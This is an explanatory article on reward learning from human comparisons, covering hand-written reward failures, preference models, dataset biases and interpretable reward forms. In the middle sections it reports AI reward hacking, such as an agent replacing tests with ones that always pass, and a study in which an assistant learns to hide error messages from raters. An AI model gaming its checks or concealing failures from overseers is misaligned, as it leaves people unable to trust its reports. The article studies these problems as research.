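# Reinforcement learning from human preferences and interpretable reward models

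## What it means to learn a goal from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human preferences is a method for training a computer program, called an agent, on a task whose goal nobody can write down exactly. People look at pairs of behaviours and say which they prefer. A second program learns from their answers how to score behaviour, and the agent trains to get high scores. Researchers first tried the method on small simulated tasks. It is now best known for its use on language models, the systems behind chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

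The scoring program is usually a neural network, and people can learn very little about what it rewards by inspecting its internal numbers. Some researchers have instead used a form that people can read, such as a decision tree. Researchers don't yet know how well such forms work beyond small simulated tasks.

### Agent, policy, trajectory, reward and return

When a car drives itself across town to an address, the agent is the software in control. Many times a second, it receives the current state (the car's position and speed, and the traffic nearby) and selects an action, such as braking or turning the wheel. It selects actions using a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. Training changes the policy. One drive from start to finish is an episode, and its step-by-step record is a trajectory.

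In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer also supplies a reward function, which attaches a number to every step. The sum of these numbers over a trajectory is the return:

$$\text{return}(\tau) = r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_n$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $n$ is the number of steps in it, and $r_1$ is the reward for the first step, $r_2$ for the second, and so on. The reward for a step can depend on the state, the action and the next state. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the average return. Many algorithms also give later rewards slightly less weight than earlier ones, but the plain sum is enough here. If the designer cares about something but leaves it out of the reward function, it has no effect on what the agent learns.

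### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

Suppose the designer gives the car one point for every metre of progress and subtracts 100 points for a collision. A car that crashes after 500 metres earns 500 points, loses 100 and ends with a return of 400. A car that never leaves its parking space ends with zero, so crashing scores higher than staying parked.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found the same error in published research. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and were able to make this comparison for nine of the reward functions. Seven gave a higher return to the car that crashed halfway than to the parked one. They then worked out how often a car could crash before each reward function would rate it below a car that stayed put. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk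 American driver aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where the comparison with real roads is unfair.)

Part of the difficulty is that progress, collisions, traffic law, fuel, vehicle wear and passenger comfort all matter in a good drive. The designer has to measure each one and weigh it against the others in a single number, and passengers, pedestrians and regulators would not agree on the weights. Most of the value of a drive also comes at its end, which gives the agent little to learn from along the way, so designers add rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving. Knox and colleagues found this practice, called reward shaping, in at least 13 of the 19 publications. It can backfire when, for example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A reward for progress can also teach an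 agent to go round in circles, collecting the same reward repeatedly without ever arriving.

Experienced designers make such errors too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. They also asked 30 experts to write a reward for a simple task on a small grid. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the expert's reward differed significantly from what the expert intended. One cause was that the experts tended to judge each step on its own, while the algorithm adds up rewards over time, so a modest reward for a repeatable step may outweigh the reward for finishing. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), driving research still paid too little attention to reward design three years after the earlier study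 by Knox and colleagues.

### Fitness and reward

What people value can differ from the signal that an agent learns from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, drew this distinction in evolutionary terms. Fitness is a score for a whole history of behaviour, and it measures what matters. Reward is the step-by-step signal that drives learning. They define the best reward function as the one that leads a given agent to the highest expected fitness over a range of environments, so it need not closely resemble fitness.

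Their main demonstration used a simulated creature on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness went up by one for each time step the creature was not hungry, and drinking earned nothing. But a thirsty creature could not eat, and thirst returned at random soon after each drink. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 when the creature was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Since the creature was hungry nearly all the time, this amounted to a small penalty for thirst. Every reward function that did better than the best one based only on fitness included such a penalty. When the penalty was too large, creatures did not eat often enough.

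A penalty for thirst is a hint about how to succeed, like the hints in the driving papers. Singh and colleagues could safely keep it because they had a formula for fitness and could test every candidate reward against it. (Booth and colleagues used a modified version of this task in their study of experts.) The designer of a self-driving car has no such formula, but does have people who can watch two drives and say which was better.

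Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, applied the distinction between fitness and reward to learning from human comparisons. Here, fitness is the judgement of a human observer, who cannot state it as a formula or even put a number on a single trajectory. A program infers the reward from the observer's comparisons and uses it as a stand-in for fitness. The true fitness of the finished policy depends on how much reward the policy earns and how well that reward matches fitness.

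### The training loop

A function learned from human judgements in this way is a reward model, and training an agent on it is preference-based reinforcement learning. The usual procedure goes round a loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the system records its trajectories.
2. A person looks at two of these recordings, or short clips from them, and marks the better one.
3. The system refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, so that preferred behaviour tends to receive a higher total score.
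4. The agent trains on the scores from the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies the next recordings.

For the car, one recording might show a quick trip that passes very close to a cyclist, and the other a slower trip that leaves plenty of room. The person picks the slower trip without having to say how many seconds of delay a metre of clearance is worth. The reward model learns that trade-off from many such choices, using a formula that links scores to the probability of each answer.

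In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran the parts of this loop in parallel. Human judges compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds. Besides choosing the better clip, they could answer that the two were equally good or that they could not compare them. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) ran the steps in sequence. After each episode, their system compared the new trajectory with some randomly chosen earlier ones, rebuilt the reward model and used it to train the agent during the next episode.

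Collecting comparisons throughout training matters because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when all the comparisons come from the beginning of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the game's true reward, and there were no comparisons of later behaviour to correct it.

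Results in this field depend partly on who or what made the comparisons. Researchers often use oracle labels, which come from a program that knows the true reward and always picks the behaviour that earns more of it. These labels take little effort to produce and allow exact measurement, but they lack the mistakes and disagreements found in human labels. In the simulated robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human labels were between half as efficient as oracle labels and equally efficient, except in one task. Human labels did better there because the instructions given to people included a useful hint about standing upright.

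### From small tasks to language models

Much of the work on learning from human ratings and rankings predates 2017. Christiano and colleagues traced their approach to studies by Akrour and others in 2012 and 2014, and their method of asking for comparisons to Wilson and others in 2012. Akrour's group studied small problems, using rewards that were weighted sums of features the researchers had chosen by hand. Such a reward is short enough to read. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks instead, which let them take on robots with dozens of moving parts and video games without hand-made features, but nobody could read the resulting reward.

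Christiano and colleagues needed little human effort to train their agents. People judged less than 1% of an agent's interactions with its environment, and a typical comparison took them three to five seconds. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Results varied on Atari video games, with 5,500 comparisons per game. On Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human labels. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which no reward function existed, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour.

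A year later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed the approach as a general strategy for making agents act as their users intend. A reward model learns what users want, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to achieve it. They assumed that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If the second assumption holds, people can train agents to do things they could not do themselves. For tasks too complex for people to judge unaided, they suggested that agents trained on simpler tasks could help evaluate the results. They presented the approach as a research direction that was not guaranteed to succeed.

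With language models, the policy is the model itself, and people compare its written responses to a prompt. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that 5,000 comparisons, each a choice among four texts, were enough to change a model's writing style. They collected 60,000 for summarising. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) described three repeatable steps: people compare summaries, a reward model learns from their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to general requests. They hired 40 contractors, whose work included ranking responses, and trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts. People preferred the responses of the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters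 (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues said they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models that learn from human preferences, from preferences generated by other language models, or from both. It cites the high cost of trained annotators as one reason to use machine judgements. When a problem has a known answer, a reward model can also learn from whether each solution is correct.

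### Two gaps between intention and behaviour

The procedure trains a reward model on a person's comparisons, then trains a policy to maximize the reward that model predicts. Either step can fail to capture what the person intended.

The learned reward may differ from what people intend. When training summarising models, Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. Some labellers seem to have treated copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy, and the models ended up copying whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people, so a check that relied on the same labellers would not have revealed the problem. Hand-written rewards have the same weakness. The forum post *Reward Function Design* describes a program that earns points when its code passes a set of tests, and that can collect them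 by replacing the tests with ones that always pass.

An agent trained on a correct reward may still pursue something else. Leike and colleagues called this the reward-result gap, the difference between the reward model and the reward that the agent's behaviour appears to maximise. The gap often has an ordinary cause, such as stalled training or too little exploration. A less obvious possible cause is goal misgeneralisation, where an agent does well in training but competently pursues a different goal in new situations. If every address in training lay on the main road, a car might learn to follow the main road, and the error would go unnoticed until a passenger asked for a side street.

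Recording the return as well as the behaviour helps to tell the two faults apart, which matters because they need different repairs. If a car drives badly but earns a high return, the reward is wrong, whereas if the return is also low, the reward may be fine and the training at fault. Knox and colleagues noted that most of the driving papers with shaped rewards did not compare policies by their return, which made it hard to tell how much the reward contributed to collisions and how much imperfect learning did.

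A readable reward addresses the first gap. If the reward model gives points for staying in the centre of the lane, a person can see this and object before the agent drives. Leike and colleagues went further and wrote that if we understand the reward function, "we know what the agent is optimizing for". This is true of the training signal, but the finished policy may follow a different goal, a problem they call the reward-result gap. Someone who has read and approved a reward therefore still needs to test the agent in situations it did not meet in training.

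## Collecting comparisons and turning them into scores

### Why people compare instead of grading

A person could mark each drive out of ten, and one mark carries more information than one choice between two drives. But consistent marking requires a stable idea of what a six looks like, and a rater's idea of a six shifts over time. Bewley and colleagues cite psychological research in which people found relative judgements easier than absolute ones and varied less in making them. Raters also differ in how generous they are. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that comparisons avoid this problem, because a harsh marker and a lenient one can still agree on which of two drives is better.

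In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged aesthetic quality both by rating and by comparing. On a scale from one to five, the harshest annotator's average rating was 2.30 and the most generous annotator's was 3.65. One annotator gave ones and fives 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Individual annotators' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they made comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement, so comparing helped modestly. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that ratings were often much noisier than comparisons across a variety of tasks, but that comparisons gave more accurate final estimates only when their own noise was low enough.

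People are much more consistent when the two items they compare are very different. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), raters agreed with one another 95% of the time about which caption fitted its image better, partly because many of the pairs differed widely. Responses from language models are harder to tell apart. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of them. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". Recording the strength of each preference is therefore worthwhile.

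Showing two items side by side can also distort judgement. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which studied language models acting as judges, found that comparison magnified unimportant differences in tone or style. Comparison could also produce circular preferences (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), which no set of scores can reproduce.

### From choices to scores

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

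$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_A - G_B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B. $G_A$ and $G_B$ are their returns according to the reward model. With language models, $G$ is usually a single score for a whole response. If the returns are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1.1 makes it 75%, and a gap of 2.2 makes it 90%. Each additional 1.1 triples the odds, so if people prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C 90% of the time.

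Thurstone's law of comparative judgement is an alternative. It treats the value of each trajectory as a bell curve instead of a single number, so the curves can overlap and the worse trajectory sometimes wins. In its simplest version, Case V, the difference between any two trajectories has a standard deviation of one:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average values, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A 75% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.67, and two such gaps in a row predict a 91% preference, compared with 90% under Bradley-Terry. As this small difference suggests, Bewley and colleagues found that switching from Thurstone to Bradley-Terry hardly affected their results. Bewley and Lecue had preferred Thurstone because its full version also estimates how uncertain each score is, and they used those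 estimates to decide what to show people next.

To fit the reward model, a program looks for the rewards that make people's actual answers most probable. It does this by minimising the negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

The loss is a sum over all the comparisons. A comparison adds 0.11 if the model gave the person's choice a 90% chance, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 2.30 if it gave only 10%. Confident mistakes therefore add the most. A tie can count as half a vote for each side. A cruder measure, the 0-1 loss, counts the comparisons the model gets the wrong way round, regardless of how confident it was.

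This determines the score of a whole trajectory, but the program must still divide that score among the steps, in a way that depends on the form of the reward model.

### Which pairs to show, and how many

Two hundred recordings make 19,900 possible pairs, far more than anyone will label. The simplest approach is to choose pairs at random. Bewley and colleagues found this satisfactory, although they were not studying how to choose pairs.

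Bewley and Lecue used an upper confidence bound. For each recording, their program takes the estimated score and adds a multiple of its uncertainty, and pairs with a high combined total are more likely to appear. A drive with a score of 5 and an uncertainty of 2 would count as 7, ahead of a drive with a score of 6 and an uncertainty of 0.5. They gave several reasons for this:

- Answers about uncertain recordings are likely to teach the model most.
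- People soon see, and can correct, behaviour that the model has scored too highly.
- The model learns to tell good behaviour from very good behaviour, so the agent is less likely to settle for mediocre results.

They also required every new pair to include at least one recording that someone had already compared. Without this rule, the recordings could split into groups with no comparisons between them, and the data would not determine one group's scores relative to another's.

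Their experiments used 600 to 620 comparisons per task, which took a person about an hour. Responses from language models differ in many more ways, and projects that train them have used tens of thousands of comparisons.

The recordings can come from a fixed collection or from the agent as it learns. A fixed collection is easier to organise. Bewley and Lecue used theirs in a survey of 62 people, but relied on one participant for live training because the work was so laborious. Their fixed recordings came from an agent trained on a hand-written reward, so where nobody can write a reward, the recordings need another source. A fixed collection also leaves out what the new agent will do later, as the early comparisons in Pong did.

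If people compare recordings at a steady rate while new ones are still arriving, the earliest recordings receive far more than their share of the comparisons. Bewley and Lecue corrected for this by making each batch of comparisons larger than the one before and including at least one recent recording in every pair. With 600 comparisons and 200 recordings arriving ten at a time, their formula gives one comparison in the first batch and 59 in the last.

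### What comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose two clips each last ten steps, and someone adds one point to the reward for every step. Both returns rise by ten and the gap between them stays the same, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same answers. Comparisons between clips of equal length, however many are collected, therefore can't show which of the two reward functions is right.

Adding the same constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid where an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there quickly. If every step earns two more points, the agent gains one point per step, and the best policy is to avoid the goal for ever. The problem arises only when episodes can vary in length, and many researchers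 avoid it by making every episode equally long. In grid tasks that end at a goal, Knox and colleagues found that the usual method failed catastrophically unless they added a workaround.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what would remain unknown about the reward function even with unlimited data. They call a reward function partially identifiable when several versions of it fit the data equally well. If people compare fragments of every length, down to single steps, and their answers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the comparisons determine the reward for every step that can occur.

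If people compare only whole trajectories, another ambiguity remains, called potential shaping. For example, a reward function might give a car five points for joining a motorway and take five away when it leaves. Ignoring discounting, these cancel out over a complete drive, so comparisons of complete drives cannot detect them. They also do not change which policy is best, so the ambiguity is harmless for training in the same environment. It matters more to someone who wants to interpret the reward function, because two functions that encourage the same driving can look quite different.

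Comparisons that contain some errors reveal more than comparisons with none. Knox and colleagues give the example of a safe action that always earns zero and a risky one that is equally likely to win points or lose 10. If a win is worth 11 points, the risky action is better on average, and if it is worth 9, the safe one is. Error-free labels, such as those from an oracle, rank a win above the safe outcome and a loss below it in both cases, so they can't show which action is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people make fewer mistakes as the gap in value between two outcomes widens, so the rate of mistakes shows how large the gap is. Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies heavily on people making errors in exactly the assumed pattern.

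Comparisons also give no information about events that could not happen in the environment where people made them. If a simulator has no ice, the score for braking on ice comes from the learning algorithm, not from anyone's preference. Asking people for their reasons can get more information from each comparison. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people chose a clip and labelled why they preferred it, and the reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reason.

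### Whether people judge by summed reward

The formula assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues describe two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. One ends just before the car crashes. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape loses the car a few points, so the first clip has the higher total, but most people would probably prefer the second.

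They proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Where actions have predictable results, the formula is:

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\text{return of the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

$V^*$ is the highest return achievable from a given state. On a grid where each step has a reward of −1, an agent five steps from the goal starts in a state with $V^* = -5$. If it takes two steps towards the goal, the clip has a return of −2 and the end state has a value of −3, so the regret is 0. If it takes two steps away, the return is still −2 but the end state's value is −7, so the regret is 4. The two clips have the same summed reward, but under the regret version of the Bradley-Terry model, the one with lower regret is more likely to be preferred.

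To test the idea, Knox and colleagues recruited people online to compare clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Participants first learned the rewards, expressed in dollars, and drove the van themselves. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, against 54% for summed reward. The regret model described people's choices better, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

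With about 180 comparisons or more, both models led to nearly optimal policies, but with fewer, the regret model succeeded more often. The summed-reward model reached these results only after the researchers added a second set of clips chosen to improve its performance. With the first set alone, it produced policies worse than acting at random. These findings all come from one small task. The regret model also requires raters to recognise good behaviour and the program to estimate $V^*$ for every candidate reward function.

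In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that if people judge by regret, the usual method learns something close to the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one available. The best action in any state scores zero and all others score less. This would explain why the method still works, because an agent that treats these scores as rewards learns the right behaviour. It also learns easily, since each step's score already reflects its long-term consequences. Errors in the estimates can lead the agent astray. For instance, if the scores for the actions around a loop add up to slightly more than zero, the agent may gain by circling for ever. A high number in a learned reward may therefore mean that an action was a good decision in its situation, not that people value the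 result for its own sake.

Later studies have found similar gaps between human judgement and summed reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics study, five volunteers could see each clip's return as they compared clips. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Even so, *SP3O* (2026) describes summed reward as the assumption behind most existing work. It proposes a compromise that considers what is likely to follow a clip without assuming that raters know the best possible behaviour.

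Regret and summed reward rank complete episodes the same way when the episodes start in the same state and actions have predictable results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore avoids the problem by comparing whole trajectories, although this makes it harder to work out which steps earned the preference. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead trains raters and redesigns the interface so that people's choices fit whichever preference model the program assumes.

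### Raters who see only part of what happened

A careful rater may still judge wrongly because something important was out of view. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an AI assistant that installs software and a rater who sees only a log. The assistant can run commands in a way that hides error messages, so if a program is missing from the log, the assistant may never have tried to install it, or may have tried and failed. A rater who is not suspicious enough will prefer the clean log to one showing an error, and training then teaches the assistant to hide its failures.

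Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy looks better to the rater because the rater overestimates it more. The opposite fault is overjustification, where the policy gives up real value to prove that it did well. In their second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. A rater who is too suspicious of silence teaches the assistant to print long logs the rater would rather not read. They proved that if raters' limited view leads training to a suboptimal policy, that policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

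Lang and colleagues tested whether the program could allow for what the rater cannot see, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. In three of four test cases, this approach led to the best policy where the standard method had failed, although they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the comparisons could not show that the rater would have minded the suppression. With real raters, researchers would also have to find out what the raters believe about the things they cannot see.

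### What raters of language-model responses favour

People who compare chatbot responses rarely explain their choices. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to recover the reasons from the data. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to represent each difference with about four features from a set of 32. A language model named each feature, for example "uses emojis". The researchers then measured how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length.

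The study applied this method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding. The features predicted people's choices with an average score of 0.672, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A neural reward model scored 0.766, so the readable features captured about two-thirds of its improvement over guessing. They also captured 84% of what was predictable from the embeddings. An earlier version of the study, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the signal in the embeddings across six datasets.

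Even the neural network's score is well short of perfect, which fits the inconsistency of human answers. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) tested ten language models on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and all scored below 0.74 when given only the text.

The table lists some of the preferences Movva and colleagues found. LMArena is a website where users vote between responses from different chatbots. PRISM and Community Alignment contain conversations about people's values.

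| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
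| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Some of these preferences conflict between datasets. Jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Raters in HH-RLHF want the model to turn down harmful requests, while LMArena users vote against refusals. Developers often combine such datasets, which gives the reward model contradictory training signals. Annotators within a dataset also disagree. In Community Alignment, most favoured bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

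These are correlations, so responses with a given feature may have won or lost for some other reason. Annotators seem to have penalized mentions of sustainability because the topic was irrelevant to the questions, rather than because they opposed it politically, since three-quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even where it is relevant.

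Raters can express a preference only about something that differs between the responses they compare. PRISM drew its responses from 21 language models, and those responses differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses reflecting different values, so people chose between responses with different content. Developers can check how the responses differ before they pay anyone to label them.

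Once researchers have identified a bad preference, they can correct it. Movva and colleagues found the LMArena comparisons where users had most clearly favoured an unsafe response over a refusal, and reversed 1,000 of them. A reward model trained on the original data picked the safe response in 8.9% of test cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. One trained on the edited data picked it in 46.2%, and its accuracy on other kinds of question was about the same.

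## Choosing the form of the reward model

The Bradley-Terry formula works with scores from any kind of function, so the designer must choose which kind to fit. That choice limits which preferences the reward model can represent and determines how much of the model a person can check before an agent trains on it.

### Linear scores, networks, trees and programs

The main forms of reward model differ in how they turn features into a reward. Features are measurements such as a car's speed, its position in the lane and its distance from the nearest cyclist.

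| Form | What it can express | What it needs | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score | Each feature adds or subtracts at a fixed rate | Features that already capture everything relevant | Every weight |
| Neural network | Almost any pattern | Raw data, such as images or text, is enough | Its scores, but not how it reaches them |
| Decision tree | Different rewards for different combinations of conditions | A modest number of meaningful features | Every rule, if the tree is small |
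| Short program | Any rule or formula that fits in code | Named variables that describe the state | Every line, for a reader who knows code |

A linear score multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$R = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \cdots + w_k x_k$$

Here the $x$ values are the features, and the program learns the weights $w$ from the comparisons. If the weight on distance from the cyclist is 2, each extra metre adds two points. The fiftieth metre then adds as much as the first, and a metre adds the same amount whatever the car's speed. Bewley and colleagues describe linear models as having "very limited expressivity" for this kind of reason. A designer can add a feature such as "closer than 1.5 metres and faster than 30 km/h", but has to know in advance which combinations matter.

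A neural network can find such combinations by itself, even in camera images, but nobody can read the result.

A decision tree lies between the two. It might first test whether the cyclist is closer than 1.5 metres. If not, the car earns one point. If so, the tree tests whether the car is going faster than 30 km/h, and the car loses eight points if it is and two if it isn't. Each reward can therefore be explained in one sentence. But every state in a leaf earns the same reward, so the tree can only represent a gradual preference in steps. If the safe distance grows steadily with speed, the tree needs many tests to approximate it. A full tree with four tests on each path has 16 leaves, and one with ten has 1,024, which is too many to read. The trees that Bewley and colleagues grew had about 20 leaves.

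These trees also need meaningful features, and a single pixel means very little. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) instead apply each test to the whole image. This removes the need for hand-made features, but readers then need pictures to work out what each test responds to.

### Rewards written as code

A program can state in one line that the safe distance grows with speed. Fitting a program to comparisons is harder, because code can't be adjusted smoothly. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a description of the task and the simulator's code, and it wrote six reward functions. The researchers trained an agent on each one, then someone watched videos of the six agents and picked the best and the worst. The language model used these choices to write six new reward functions,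 and the cycle ran five times.

The whole process took the equivalent of 49 comparisons. With oracle labels, it beat neural reward models trained on 15,000 comparisons in seven of nine simulated robot tasks. All the methods tied on the other two, which were very easy. Much of this advantage came from the language model's existing knowledge and its access to the simulator's code. When the language model wrote 30 reward functions without any feedback, the best of them also beat the neural reward models on all seven tasks.

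Feedback mattered more when the goal was hard to define, as in making a simulated humanoid jump like a real person. The humanoid most often learned to hop, lifting one leg and pushing off with the other. A volunteer's choices led to a jump from both legs, and 17 of 20 other people preferred it to the best jump produced without feedback. The volunteers judged videos, though, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could spot a fault by reading the code. They had to wait several hours between rounds while new agents trained.

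*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) learned programs from demonstrations instead of comparisons. A language model wrote functions to score an expert's states above other states, then revised them after seeing examples they had scored wrongly. In a set of maze tasks, eight demonstrations per task were enough to separate the expert's states from the others perfectly. On a simulated humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers, agents trained on the programs scored about 5,900, compared with 6,500 for the best neural methods. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model had trouble reasoning about so many numbers, and consider neural networks better suited to images.

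Programs are easy to read and change, according to *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), but they shift much of the difficulty to breaking down the task and supplying the right variables. If the variables leave out something important, a program can be precise and still reward the wrong behaviour.

### The case for a readable reward

Bewley and colleagues argue that a learned reward has a "triple status". It explains the preferences people expressed, it sets a norm for the agent's behaviour, and it is the causal link between the two. If a self-driving car passes too close to cyclists, an engineer with a readable reward can look up how much reward a close pass earns. If the reward is high, the engineer can trace it back to the comparisons that produced it.

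Another argument is that goals are often simpler than the behaviour that achieves them. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, borrow the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose friend drives them to the airport. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but knows the destination. They expect this difference in complexity to grow, because agents will become more complex much faster than human goals do. Their argument is weaker if people judge by regret, since the learned reward may then contain a good deal of strategy as well as the goal.

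Kalra and Brown stress that developers using a neural reward model often have to train an agent before they can tell whether the reward is right, whereas a tree can show the mistake beforehand. Their example is CartPole, a standard task in which a cart slides along a track while balancing a pole. An oracle labelled the recordings, favouring those that kept the pole nearly upright and the cart within a set stretch of track. But the recordings came from an agent that moved at random, and the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge. The resulting tree had a clear rule about the pole's angle and none about the cart's position. An agent trained on this reward still performed well from the usual starting point, so watching it there would not have revealed the omission.

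A small model may also be less prone to causal confusion, in which it rewards something that merely accompanied good behaviour. Michaud and colleagues give the example of a car that learns to value braking when a dashboard light is on, because the light came on whenever a human driver braked. Bewley and colleagues cite evidence that larger reward models are more likely to make this kind of mistake.

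Rudin (2018) makes the general case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that accuracy doesn't necessarily require an uninterpretable model, because simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped her team correct problems in the data, which led to significant improvements. She also reports that three rules based on age and past crimes were as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 inputs.

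Rudin also objects that an explanation of an unreadable model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model completely, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when. The engineer also has two models to debug instead of one. Errors in the explanation are especially worrying for rewards, because an agent in training seeks out whatever scores highly, including where the explanation is wrong.

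*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites her proposal that nobody should use an unreadable model for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Her claim about accuracy is strongest for features like a car's speed and position. She accepts that neural networks have major advantages with images, but thinks designers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy.

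### The case for explaining a network afterwards

Readable forms can make the whole method perform worse, which is why *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) favours explaining the reward model after training. An inaccurate reward is a safety problem because the agent learns from the reward, including its errors. For example, a decision tree with no feature for sudden jolts may look sensible to every reader but omit something that passengers' choices showed they cared about.

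Choosing features by hand also brings back part of the problem that comparisons are supposed to solve, because someone must list everything that might matter. A network can learn considerations that nobody listed, and a good explanation could then reveal them. Developers can also apply post hoc explanation methods to reward models they already have. The case for using a network and explaining it afterwards depends on how well the explanations work.

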